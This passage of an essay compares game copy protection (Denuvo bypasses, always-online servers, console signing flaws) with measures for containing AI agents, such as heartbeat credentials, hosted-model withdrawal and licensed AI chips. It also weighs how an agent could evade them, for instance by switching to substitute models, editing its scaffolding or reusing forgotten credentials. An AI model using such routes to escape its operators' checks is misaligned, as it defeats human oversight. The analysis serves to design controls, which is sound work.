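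Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and perhaps win over some customers who had stayed away because of it. Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix have already used Denuvo at launch and removed it months later. They may also do this to save money, since some reports say that Denuvo's contracts include monthly or per-activation charges that end when the publisher removes the software.

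The study supports the publishers' case fairly well for the years it covers. A delay of a few weeks was worth a noticeable part of a game's revenue, and Denuvo often provided that delay, though this doesn't show that it could keep doing so.

### Release-day bypasses in 2026

Late in 2025 a cracker described the tools for attacking Denuvo as "maturing" (Flores, 2025, *Video Game Pirate Says Their Toolset For Cracking Denuvo Games Is "Maturing"*). The larger change came from elsewhere in December, when a group called MKDev released a demonstration for the game *Persona 5 Royal*, with documentation of how it worked. It used a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system and controls how the hardware appears to it. Businesses use hypervisors every day to run several virtual computers on one machine. MKDev's hypervisor intercepted Denuvo's checks from beneath Windows.

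This is a bypass rather than a crack, because it satisfies the checks from outside and leaves the game mostly unchanged. To crack a game, someone has to find the checks in code that Denuvo has made as unreadable as possible, then repeat much of that work for the next game. A bypass can leave the checks in place and imitate the machine they test for. As with dongle emulators, the work of building it carries over from one program to the next.

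*Borderlands 4* was the first notable game to have its protection bypassed this way. Pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* about an hour after its release and *Crimson Desert* on its release day. TechSpot reported that a group called DenuvOwO was releasing tens of bypasses a day in the spring. DSOGaming reported in April that pirates could play *Pragmata* a day before it went on sale.

The older games went quickly too. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games into smaller downloads, was watching a list of 52 protected games, including some sports titles, that nobody had cracked or bypassed. Flores's *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games* reported that the list was empty nearly a month later. The claim comes from the pirates and counts bypasses together with cracks. According to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*, it also leaves out games for virtual-reality headsets.

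Emptying the list did little commercial damage, because by Volckmann's figures most of the games on it had little revenue left to lose. The damage came from the release-day bypasses, and his 20% may be too high even for those, because using one meant switching off several of Windows' own defences and installing a hypervisor written by pirates. Some people who would have downloaded an ordinary crack must have decided against that. Popular repackers at first refused to carry such releases, and labelled them clearly when they relented. Getting a free copy therefore still involved some trouble and risk after the check itself had stopped working, but nobody has measured how many sales that saved.

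Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, said at the end of March that the company was already working on new versions for the affected games and that they would not reduce performance. Irdeto also promised not to reach any deeper into players' systems. Kirigiri, who had released some of the bypasses, argued that Denuvo could never detect them properly on those terms, because the hypervisor runs below Windows and Denuvo runs above it. Kirigiri had an interest in saying so, and the argument is probably too strong, since a program can look for mistakes in an imitation even when it can't inspect whatever is producing it. But Irdeto still had to solve the problem Kirigiri described, because code that gets all its information about a machine from the layers beneath it depends on those layers to supply accurate information.

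### The lawsuit against voices38

While the bypasses drew attention, voices38 kept making the older kind of crack, which patches Denuvo's checks directly without requiring users to disable anything. In early September, voices38 released five at once after a 21-day pause. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, judged that the cracker's tools had become highly effective.

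Later that month Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games, from old football titles such as *FIFA 20*, where a crack could do little financial harm by now, to new releases such as *Resident Evil Requiem*. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them. It relied on the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing digital locks and lets anyone harmed by this sue. The company asked for damages and for an order that would also cover future games. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, thought it was the first time Denuvo had taken a cracker to an American court. He added that a ruling could be useful even if nobody identified the defendant, because it would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed, and might frighten others.

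The lawsuit against voices38 seems to have frightened others almost immediately. On 28 September DenuvOwO, the group that had done most to spread the new bypasses, announced that it was stopping. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, connected the decision with the legal move to identify voices38. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a member of the group cited legal action as a concern.

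The person Denuvo had sued carried on. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* that in October the company asked the court for permission to demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which owns Steam. The court agreed on 16 October. Discord had only a deleted account with no e-mail address, phone number or IP address. Reddit handed over nothing and raised eleven objections. Valve produced records for seven accounts, but each had a different e-mail address, the billing names differed, and the billing and login data pointed to several countries, including Germany, Brazil, India and Kazakhstan. Someone had marked one of these accounts as deleted on the day of the court's decision.

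Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that in the second half of November Denuvo told the court it still did not have voices38's name and asked for 90 more days. It wanted to pursue e-mail providers, internet providers, a private file-sharing site and the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with each release. By then voices38 had written on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal", cracked *Atomfall* in October and just released a crack of *Phantom Blade Zero*.

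By the start of December, DenuvOwO was gone, which reduced one of Denuvo's two problems. DenuvOwO's technique remained available, however, because MKDev had published the documentation a year earlier. The other problem was unchanged, because the most productive maker of ordinary cracks was still anonymous and working.

### What the delay depended on

For most of Denuvo's history, very few people could crack it. Tom's Hardware attributes this to the need for an unusual combination of technical ability, stubbornness and free time, which people seldom offer without pay. When only one or two such people remained, how long a game stayed protected depended on their moods and working habits. A publisher could benefit from this for years without knowing how strong its protection was.

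Delay that comes from scarce skill can end suddenly, because the skill stops being scarce once somebody puts it into a tool. Schneier's Joe User could never have written a hypervisor, but he could download one. Voices38's improving tools had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since they let one person do what might otherwise have taken several. In November 2025, a publisher could see that most Denuvo games of the previous five years had gone uncracked through their launch and well beyond it. That record was good evidence by any normal standard, but within a few months it was a poor guide to how long the next game would last.

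An operator who estimates how long a check will hold against an AI agent has the same difficulty. The estimate has to come from past attempts, and a new model or a published technique can suddenly make those attempts irrelevant. A check that held for a month against last year's agents might not hold for the one day that the operator's plans require.

Denuvo's protection also held for long periods because the company kept working on it, watching what crackers did and preparing the next version. Publishers were in effect buying a service. The protection in *Dungeon Master* shipped once and had to hold without updates. An operator who adds a check to an agent and then leaves it alone for two years is closer to FTL's position, and has probably hidden the check less well than FTL did.

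The effect of the law is harder to judge from a single autumn. DenuvOwO stopped without being sued, while voices38 continued despite a lawsuit. They may simply have differed in how confident they were of staying anonymous. Legal risk slows down people who think they might be found, but it is unclear whether anything similar could hold back an agent.

Even a delay that an operator can count on is worth something different to an operator than to a publisher. The publisher doesn't have to do anything with it. Customers buy the game while they wait for a crack that hasn't come, and the money is in the bank when it does. An operator gains nothing from an agent's being held up for three days unless someone uses the three days. Put as a rule, the check has to satisfy

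T_hold > T_notice + T_stop,

where T_hold is the time the agent needs to get past it, T_notice is the time until someone realises that the agent is trying, and T_stop is the time it takes to shut the agent down by some other means. A check that holds for a month is useless if nobody looks at the logs for six weeks, and one that holds for an hour may be plenty if an alarm goes off at the first attempt.

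The publisher's risk is also temporary. After twelve weeks a crack costs the publisher almost nothing in lost sales, so it can remove Denuvo and stop paying for it. An agent with access to a company's mail and databases can do as much damage in its thirteenth week as in its first, and perhaps more if people have since trusted it with more work, so its operator never reaches a point where the check is no longer needed.

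## The view that a dependency holds when a needed part stays on a server

An operator who can never retire a check would prefer one that does not depend on attackers being slow. People who hold the third view would base such a check on a part that the attacker's machine lacks. A cracker can change any code on his own computer, but if the program needs a part that the maker never sent, he has to rebuild or steal it. Controlling his own machine helps him much less with that, because it only lets him watch what the program sends and receives.

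The protection a server gives a product depends on what the server does, and makers have sometimes called a server essential when it did very little.

### Servers that only approve

Windows XP, which Microsoft released in 2001, required home users to activate their copies over the internet or by telephone. The disc held the whole operating system, and activation only authorised its use. Microsoft also sold large organisations an edition that ran without activation, so pirates could copy that edition and use it without contacting the server.

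As with a dongle, a signature on the server's reply stops people from forging the reply but not from removing the request. Activation does let the maker refuse a product key that is used on a thousand machines, which catches customers who share keys, but it has no effect on a copy that never contacts the server.

### Ubisoft's game data

In January 2010 the French publisher Ubisoft announced a system that required an internet connection throughout play, even for someone playing alone. The game paused whenever the connection dropped, according to Softpedia's *Crackers ask the company to focus on games in the future* (2010). An article shared in February by Slashdot's *The Awful Anti-Pirate System That Will Probably Work* argued that crackers would take longer than usual to remove the system, contrary to what many people expected. According to the article, the code for saving and loading depended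 on exchanging data with a distant server, and crackers would have to replace all of that.

Supposed cracks of the first two games, *Assassin's Creed II* and the submarine game *Silent Hunter 5*, appeared almost at once, but Ubisoft replied that they were incomplete. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Unsilent Hunter* collected comments from downloaders. Several reported that *Silent Hunter 5* stopped after the tutorial or the first mission because it fetched its missions from Ubisoft as the player advanced, though another claimed to be playing the second mission without trouble. Anonymous comments on file-sharing sites are poor evidence, but Rock Paper Shotgun thought Ubisoft was probably right, and guessed that a full crack would follow once somebody had played through a paid copy and collected the files.

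A buggy imitation of Ubisoft's server came out in March. On 23 April, Game Informer's *Ubisoft DRM Hacked* (2010) reported that the cracking group Skidrow had since released a version that removed the system altogether. Skidrow said its version took weeks of hard work and boasted that the imitation server could not compare with it. The games columnist Shamus (2010), in *Experienced Points*, estimated that the system lasted about six weeks. If the later estimates for Denuvo games also applied in 2010, those six weeks would have saved about three quarters of the revenue that a crack in the first week would have cost.

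Ubisoft's customers suffered outages during those weeks. Faylor (2010) reported in *Ubisoft DRM Issues Leave Games Temporarily Unplayable for Some (Updated)* that attackers flooded the servers with traffic on Sunday 7 March, from 2:30 in the afternoon until 9 in the evening, Paris time. Ubisoft said that 95% of players noticed nothing and that the rest could not start a session. A second attack came the next day. On another occasion, Ubisoft caused the problem itself by moving its servers, which shut out people who had bought *The Settlers 7* and two other games, according to a forum post on TechPowerUp.

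These outages show that an unmodified game stopped working without its server, but they are not evidence about modified copies. After April, a fault at Ubisoft could not affect people with modified copies. By September 2012 Ubisoft had given up the permanent connection for its next big release. It told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *Ubisoft On DRM, Piracy And PC Games* (2012), that *Assassin's Creed III* would need one activation and would then run offline.

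### Why crackers could record what Ubisoft withheld

A mission file is the same for every player, so one paying customer can pass it on to everybody else. Shamus argued that a cracker facing a game that keeps its content on a server can either recreate work that a small team spent months on, or play through every possible scenario and collect what the server sends.

Collecting is quicker than it sounds if people cooperate. Suppose a game picks one of *N* equally likely pieces of content for each session. The average number of sessions before someone has seen every piece is

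*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*),

which is about 519 for a hundred pieces. That might take a single player a year, but a few hundred players who pooled their recordings could finish in an evening.

Shamus thought a publisher could make recording much harder. In a game such as *World of Warcraft*, the player's program requests the details of a town and the server replies, so an outsider can match each request with its answer. He suggested a server that watches what the player does and sends data unprompted, sometimes after a delay, so outsiders would be unsure what had triggered it. He accepted that this only hides the rules, but argued that it is good enough when a publisher needs them hidden for just a few months.

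One of his readers proposed putting the same data on the disc, encrypted, so that people could play when the server was down. But the user's machine could then supply the data without the server, so the data would no longer be withheld.

### SimCity and its region

*SimCity*, a city-building game that Electronic Arts published in March 2013, also needed a permanent connection. Its studio, Maxis, told the press that the servers did some of the game's calculations and that an offline version would take significant engineering. But GameSpot's *SimCity servers aren't required, offline mode possible* quotes an anonymous person who had worked on the game as saying that the servers did none of the computation that simulated the player's city.

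The player UKAzzer soon supported that account by altering the game to run offline indefinitely. Normally a timer ended the session some time after the connection failed. Kato (2013), in *SimCity Modded For Offline Play*, reported the change on 14 March, about a week after the game went on sale. Players still had to reconnect to save a city. The altered game also lacked the regional features, which link a city to its neighbours, but Rock Paper Shotgun's *Modder Runs SimCity Offline, Maxis Remains Silent* concluded that it was missing only a way to save on the player's own computer.

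Maxis later built an official offline mode, which its lead engineer, Simon Fox, said took more than six and a half months. PC Gamer's *SimCity's upcoming offline mode the result of six and a half months* quotes him explaining that the game regularly contacted the servers for the state of the region, including workers and trade, and could not keep the simulation running properly without it. His team had to rewrite the regional system in another programming language and rework saving and loading. Fox had a reason to make the job sound big, since his company had insisted that it would be, but the parts he listed match what UKAzzer's version lacked.

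Both sides were therefore partly right. The city ran offline within about a week because its simulation was already on the player's computer. The region was on the server, and its own developers, who had the original code, needed half a year to move it.

### Diablo III and The Crew

Blizzard released *Diablo III* in May 2012 with far more of the game on its servers. A replacement server, which outsiders later wrote to do the work of Blizzard's, gives an idea of how much. According to SourceForge's *DiIiS Project*, it generates items and dungeons, controls the enemies, runs the quests, and tracks accounts and each character's progress. A customer's copy of *Diablo III* had the pictures, sounds and controls, but needed the server for most of what happened in the game.

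Skidrow released a replacement server for Diablo III fairly early, but GameBanshee's *Diablo III Server Emulator Gaining Traction* describes it as a beta in which users should expect bugs. Blizzard's president, Mike Morhaime, said some time after the launch that the company had not yet found a working crack. He also denied that copy protection was the main purpose of the always-online requirement, according to PC Gamer's *Diablo 3 always-online requirement "critical" to D3's "long-term integrity" says Blizzard boss*. Blizzard wanted players to keep the same characters whether they played alone or with friends, and it ran an auction house where players sold items for real money. Both would have suffered if players could edit their characters at home.

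Ten years after Diablo 3 launched, a Russian group called Blizzless released a replacement server that let people play the story offline, according to Fossbytes' *Diablo 3 Server Emulation Crack Released After 10 Years*. The project covers only what SourceForge calls a "significant portion" of the game, and its programmers are still working on it.

The ten-year figure exaggerates the difficulty, because nobody worked steadily on a replacement for that long. *Diablo III* had sold more than 30 million copies by 2015, and many of the people with the skill to write a replacement could have bought the game instead.

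*The Crew*, an online racing game from 2014, better shows the effort involved in replacing a server. Ubisoft announced in late 2023 that it would close the game's servers, and the game became unplayable on 1 April 2024. Ubisoft then began revoking customers' licenses. According to Notebookcheck, a team with five core members had started on a replacement in December 2023 and had recorded the traffic between the game and Ubisoft's servers while they were still running. PC Gamer's *The Crew is set to spring back to life* reported that the replacement would work only on PCs and only for people who had the original game files. It came out in September 2025, as VGC's *Devs behind fan-made The Crew resurrection project says it's not their problem* confirms, about 21 months after the project began. A team member said it could get past the revoked licenses without modifying the game's files.

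For almost a year and a half, nobody could play a game that people had bought and badly wanted back, which strongly supports the third view. But recordings of the server's answers were important to the project, and the team could make them only before the closure. A maker can't take back answers like these by withdrawing the server later.

### A hosted model and a downloaded one

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model. The developer has nothing left to withhold, and any license check that comes with the file is a local check. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and customers send and receive text.

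In 2010 one of Shamus's readers tried to imagine a permanent connection that players might welcome. He described a game whose weather, economy and characters took a small network of computers to run. Another reader objected that building all of that would make the game too expensive. A hosted AI model is close to what the first reader described, and its developer has already paid to build it.

Recording replies from such a server would not work in practice, because a collection of old replies will almost never contain the one an agent needs next. There are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, ways to arrange twenty words from a vocabulary of ten thousand. An outsider could instead train a new model on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. Like the replacement servers written for games, the new model can be useful while falling short of the original. Someone could also steal the hosted model's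 weights, which would make it as hard to withdraw as a model whose weights had been published.

Hardware complicates the comparison a little, because a person with a copy of a very large model still needs expensive machines to run it. Even published weights therefore leave some dependence on whoever owns the machines, whether or not the chips have a license built in.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

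In June 2026 a US government order tested how completely a host can withdraw a model. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It provided Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived on 12 June. It required the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody and left its other models running.

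The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this justified the order, but it complied and trained a new filter against the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June and general access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary confirmed the change. A set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

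For almost three weeks, Anthropic switched off a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use, without needing their cooperation or changing anything on their computers. If it had published the weights, the same order could have stopped little besides new downloads. Blockchain Commons, which campaigns for people to own their digital tools, took the shutdown as a reason for users to own their AI too, and to keep the model, the hardware and the keys in their own hands. Its opinion piece gives the same account of the mechanism as the third view, but differs on whether the mechanism is desirable.

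The shutdown also cut off American customers. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A host can cut off only the groups it can tell apart, so an operator who wants to stop one agent and leave forty others running must give each its own account or key beforehand.

Like Ubisoft's outages, the case doesn't show whether a dependency would contain an agent that resisted, because it involved ordinary customers who had no plan to resist. Blockchain Commons called the immediate disruption minor, since the two models were only days old and Anthropic's other models still worked. A customer whose agent had stopped could connect it to one of those, and an agent able to edit its own scaffolding might make the switch itself.

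### Credentials that other machines verify

The tool gateway in the running example is also a dependency on something kept elsewhere. It needs a credential that expires quickly and whose validity is not decided on the agent's own machine.

Deochake's heartbeat design aims at this, and also at a problem with services that must ask a central authority whether a credential is still valid: a network fault can leave them relying on old information. The service already holds the parent agent's public key. When a sub-agent connects, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with the parent's latest heartbeat and returns the result. Without contacting anyone else, the service then verifies both signatures, confirms that the sub-agent belongs to this parent, and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age.

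The clock belongs to the service, so an attacker would have to tamper with the machine that refuses the request to turn the clock back. An accidental error in the clock can still prolong access. When Deochake simulated a service whose clock was 30 seconds slow, the sub-agents kept their access for 70 seconds instead of 40.

The measured delays came close to the calculated limits. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, access ended 39.2 seconds after the parent stopped, against a limit of 40. With a heartbeat every two seconds, it ended after 7.8 seconds, against a limit of 8. In a test with three levels of agents, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, over its limit of 8, although the paper counts that test as a pass.

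Deochake also ran the design with real agents, built on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. Five worker agents were busy with tasks when he killed the agent in charge of them. With ordinary hour-long tokens, they made another 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds he let them run. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. At four calls a second, even a 40-second limit allows about 160 actions, some of which could be hard to undo.

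In another experiment, he gave a worker a hostile instruction to ignore all authentication errors and continue. A worker restrained only by guardrails made 20 more tool calls. The worker with heartbeats tried ten times and failed each time. This supports the claim that persuading the model does not help if the refusal happens outside it. It is weaker evidence about an agent that edits code, because the instruction was to keep trying, not to remove the check. The paper describes fitting the design to several agent frameworks by wrapping tool calls in 14 to 18 lines of code. If that wrapper runs on the agent's machine and the service receiving the calls does not repeat the verification, the agent faces only a local check.

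The service does perform a yes-or-no check, but the check holds because it and the data behind it are on the service's machine, which an attacker would have to break into.

Anyone who extracts the parent's signing key can also produce heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to send every service a message withdrawing the key, which is the kind of network dependence the design was meant to avoid. Deochake would keep the key in secure hardware. In the running example, the operator can more simply keep the key that signs the hourly renewals on a machine the agent cannot reach.

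Short lifetimes bring back the always-online problem on a smaller scale. Under the ten-second setting, well-behaved agents stop after 40 seconds without receiving a heartbeat. Occasional losses matter much less, because an agent has to miss several heartbeats in a row before it stops. In a simulation where a tenth of all heartbeats were lost, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests.

### Substitutes

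The most serious objection to this view is that an agent may not need the particular thing its operator withholds. A *Diablo III* player wanted that particular game, but an agent with a task to finish might be able to use a different model, another account or a service the operator never thought about.

The objection is strong for models. Anthropic examined the report that had led to the order and found that weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic was defending its product and the finding covers a narrow set of tasks, so it doesn't show that models are interchangeable in general. Still, when Fable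 5's filters block a request, the service sends it to Opus 4.8 as a substitute.

Depending on a hosted model therefore restrains an agent to the extent that the model does the agent's task better than the best replacement the agent can get. An agent partway through a very hard research problem might get nowhere with a weaker model. One that only needs to copy files and send messages would work almost as well. The restraint also weakens as cheaper models improve, even if the operator does everything right.

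To replace the hosted model, the agent needs either a network connection to another host and an account there, or a model's weights and a machine that can run them. An operator can let the agent's computer connect only to the gateway, so that without a renewal the agent can reach neither the hosted model nor its rivals. But the containment then depends on the network rules rather than on the hosted model, and those rules hold only if they operate outside the agent's control.

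Whether an operator can cut off an agent's access to accounts depends partly on how the operator issues them. In one of Deochake's tests, an attacker stole a sub-agent's key and latest heartbeat and used them alongside the real sub-agent. Both lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped, because both needed fresh heartbeats from it. A permanent password in a forgotten settings file needs no renewal, so an agent that finds one could still get in after the hourly renewal stops.

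The objection is weakest for things that exist in only one place. A replacement server gave *Diablo III* players the quests, but not the characters they had stored with Blizzard or the buyers in its auction house. Similarly, an agent can find another model, but there is no second copy of its employer's live customer database, and no outside service can approve a payment from the employer's bank account. An operator who wants a dependency to last would do better to build it around such access than around the model.

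Even then, an agent can keep what it has already read. The team behind *The Crew*'s replacement server recorded the original server's responses while Ubisoft was still running it. Similarly, an agent that has worked through customer records for a week may hold a copy of them. When the renewals stop, the gateway can prevent the agent from reading new records or changing old ones, but it cannot retrieve that copy.

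## Licenses enforced by hardware, from game consoles to AI chips

A server protects the part a program needs by keeping it off the customer's machine. Hardware makers try to get similar protection inside a machine the customer already has by putting the license check and the keys it relies on into a chip that, if the design works, the customer cannot read or rewrite.

Most of these are still yes-or-no checks. A games console contains everything it needs to play a copied game, and the only obstacle is code that stops the game from starting. The argument for enforcing the check in hardware is that it prevents the owner from editing that code.

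### Keys, firmware and signed statements

A chip, like the better dongles, can hold a secret key that its circuits use to sign messages but never output. Someone who takes over the machine can request signatures while they have access, but cannot copy the key and keep signing after their access ends.

The chip can also verify the software that runs on it, starting with the firmware, which is built into the device and runs first. In a verified start-up, code fixed in the silicon checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on. If a cracker changes a single instruction, the signature no longer matches and the machine stops. Crackers therefore can't edit the branch that they would edit in an ordinary program.

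Signature checks alone do not stop someone from installing old firmware, which still has a valid signature and contains any flaws found since its release. Manufacturers prevent this with rollback protection. The chip records the lowest version it will accept in a counter that can only increase, often a row of fuses that cannot be restored once burned. Reverting to an old copy of the disk can defeat an expiry timer in software, but it does not reset this counter.

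Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about what it is and which software it is running. As the machine starts, the chip builds up a fingerprint by the rule

m_new = H(m_old, c),

where c is the next piece of code and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short number and is impractical to reverse. A change to any piece changes the final number. The chip signs that number together with a fresh random one from whoever requested the statement, so an old statement is useless. Attestation doesn't stop anything by itself. It gives a distant service grounds for refusing, so the decision moves to a machine that the attacker doesn't control.

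### PlayStation 3 and Xbox One

3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares securing a console against its owner to building a shelter on hostile ground, where the shelter must still be easy to enter for anyone with the right key.

Sony's PlayStation 3, on sale from late 2006, accepted only software with Sony's signature. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed at a hackers' conference in Berlin that Sony had been producing those signatures wrongly. Leaving out some details of the arithmetic, a signature of this type satisfies

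s × k = h + r × d,

where d is the maker's secret key, k is a random number that the signer must choose afresh each time, and anyone can read or compute s, h and r. One equation with two unknowns has no single solution, and each further signature adds another unknown along with another equation. But Sony had used the same k every time. Two signatures then gave two equations for the same two unknowns, and anybody who remembered their school algebra could solve them for the secret key.

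The mistake was in how Sony signed its software, so the quality of the consoles' chips made no difference. The signing key was short enough to post on a web page, and it worked on every console that trusted it. Sony could send out an update, but it would only reach consoles whose owners chose to install it.

Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013. Tony Chen, who worked on its security, noted in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that people had modified every console since the first Atari to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One had gone almost six years without this happening. According to Pure Xbox (2026), the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first major hack of the console in March 2026, over 12 years after its launch. He briefly disturbed the chip's power supply as it started, making the chip skip instructions.

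Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains why the console resisted hacking for so long. Microsoft protected and signed each layer of its software separately and kept changing the keys, so breaking one version didn't give access to the next. The exception was the tiny program built into the chip that starts all the other software. Gaasedelen attacked that program, and Microsoft can't repair it because it is permanent, which had also kept owners from rewriting it.

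According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the attack needs two disturbances to succeed in the same start-up. Each works about once in a hundred tries, so both work together about once in 10,000. Before that, finding the right settings takes millions of restarts. If a restart takes ten seconds, which is only a guess, a million restarts take almost four months and 10,000 take more than a day.

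TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the method as limited to the original model and impractical for most people. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone could build the method into an add-on chip that handles the timing automatically. Such a chip would help console owners in roughly the way the hypervisor bypasses helped players of Denuvo games. Even so, the console went unhacked for twelve years, far longer than a publisher needs to sell a game.

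Some of the difference between the two consoles may come from who was trying to break them. Microsoft gave hobbyists an authorised way to run their own programs on the Xbox One. Sony had withdrawn a similar feature from the PlayStation 3 in April 2010, a few months before the break, which annoyed people who had the skills to attack it. The dates don't show how much of the difference came from this and how much from the quality of the engineering. The PlayStation 3 break was clearly easier to reuse, because it produced a number that anyone could copy, whereas somebody has to repeat the Xbox One procedure, with tools, on each console.

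### Attacks on attestation in 2025

Intel and AMD sell server processors that keep a customer's data encrypted in memory, so that even the people who run the data centre should not be able to read it. The processor signs an attestation that this protection is in place, and the customer relies on it before sending any data. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published several attacks on these processors that require physical access to the machine. One, called Battering RAM, used a device built for about $50 to gain access to the protected data. Another, TEE.fail, cost less than $1,000 and extracted the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection, and the TEE.fail researchers showed that this could also undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips.

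Intel and AMD consider attacks by people with physical access outside the scope of these features. That is reasonable for defending against remote hackers, but it doesn't help when the suspect is the chip's owner, who has physical access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) makes the same point about security components in general. They were designed against other threats and need to be tested again before a government uses them to police chip owners. A manufacturer can revoke a stolen attestation key, but only after it notices the theft.

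### A license for a set amount of computation

Offline licensing would put a license check into the chips that train and run AI models. A regulator signs a license for a certain amount of computation, and the chip stops when it has used that amount. The regulator can then switch off a chip by withholding the next license, even if the chip has no network connection. Earlier reports had outlined the idea, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops a version simple enough to install on some existing chips as a firmware update.

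Petrie's license is a small signed file that contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the identifier of the chip it is for, and a serial number. When the chip starts, it checks for a license that has the regulator's signature, the chip's own identifier, and a higher serial number than any license it has used. If it finds one, it records the serial number and adds the allowed cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If there is none, it stays halted.

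Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days.

The design depends on three hardware features: verified firmware, rollback protection, and memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't easily change. Nvidia's public description of its H100, a widely used AI chip, mentions the first two. Petrie infers the third, because a chip has to store its minimum firmware version somewhere. He also recommends attestation, duplicate meters that can expose tampering with one of them, and packaging that shows whether somebody has opened it, though he considers these less important. In 2024 he estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and about a year until deployment. A version built into the hardware would take two to four years.

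Nvidia had already imposed a related restriction in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build, because the mining limiter had to detect what kind of job the card was running. Miners could try to evade the limiter by disguising mining as another job, but this would not work against offline licensing, because its meter counts every cycle regardless of the job.

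The memory requirement is hard to meet. Petrie would like to record used licenses in fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, burns one per license and works for five years, each license has to last about 18 days. A regulator that stopped issuing licenses might then wait more than two weeks for the chip to stop. Renewing the license every hour, as in the running example, would require almost 44,000 fuses.

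Petrie offers an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. The chip generates a request containing a random number, the owner passes it to the regulator, and the chip accepts only a reply in which the regulator has signed that number, so it doesn't have to keep a record of which licenses it has used. This allows much shorter renewal periods, but the chip again depends on the regulator to answer promptly.

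### The argument from thousands of chips

Petrie concedes that many attacks are possible. Someone could tamper with the meter, run the chip in a way that avoids checking the meter against the allowance, or disable the part that halts the chip. Owners could also stockpile licenses while the regulator is still issuing them. To prevent this, he suggests that the regulator require attested proof that an owner has used its old licenses before issuing new ones.

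He accepts that his firmware version is not fully secure, especially against physical tampering. But he argues that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a tampering method that needs delicate work or expensive equipment for each one may be too slow and unreliable to be useful. For example, if each chip takes a day, one technician would need 40 working years to alter 10,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues put the largest training projects at more than 100,000 chips, which would take more than 400 working years at the same rate.

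The Xbox One supports this argument, since attackers have to repeat the hack on every console. The argument is less reassuring against a determined government, which could put forty technicians to work for a year. It also covers only training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, sometimes a single server's worth, and a person who wants to keep one agent going could spend several days on each chip.

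The PlayStation 3 is the better guide to the attacks that worry Petrie most, those that are inexpensive to apply to thousands of chips. Anyone with the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licenses, and anyone with the manufacturer's could sign firmware that has no license check. A single faulty firmware release could also let attackers bypass the check, because chips that never install the fix stay vulnerable indefinitely. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or perhaps two thirds of an approved group, to sign each license, so that stealing one key isn't enough. He also proposes paying outsiders to find flaws before release. These are conventional precautions, but Sony's key was exposed even though the company presumably thought it was protecting it.

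### Proposals and bills up to December 2026

O'Gara and colleagues, who drew on a workshop held in August 2024, treat offline licensing as one of several mechanisms and leave more of its design open. A chip might measure memory transfers or energy use instead of clock cycles, or several of these at once, and might slow down instead of stopping when its license ends. They point out that a similar commercial product already exists, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a license to unlock functions already in the processor.

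They are less confident than Petrie about physical attacks. The microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper, though larger and denser chips make the relevant circuits harder to find. Sealed enclosures that detect tampering would help, but AI chips need heavy cooling and regular repairs, and the sensors give false alarms. If each chip's sensor gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day.

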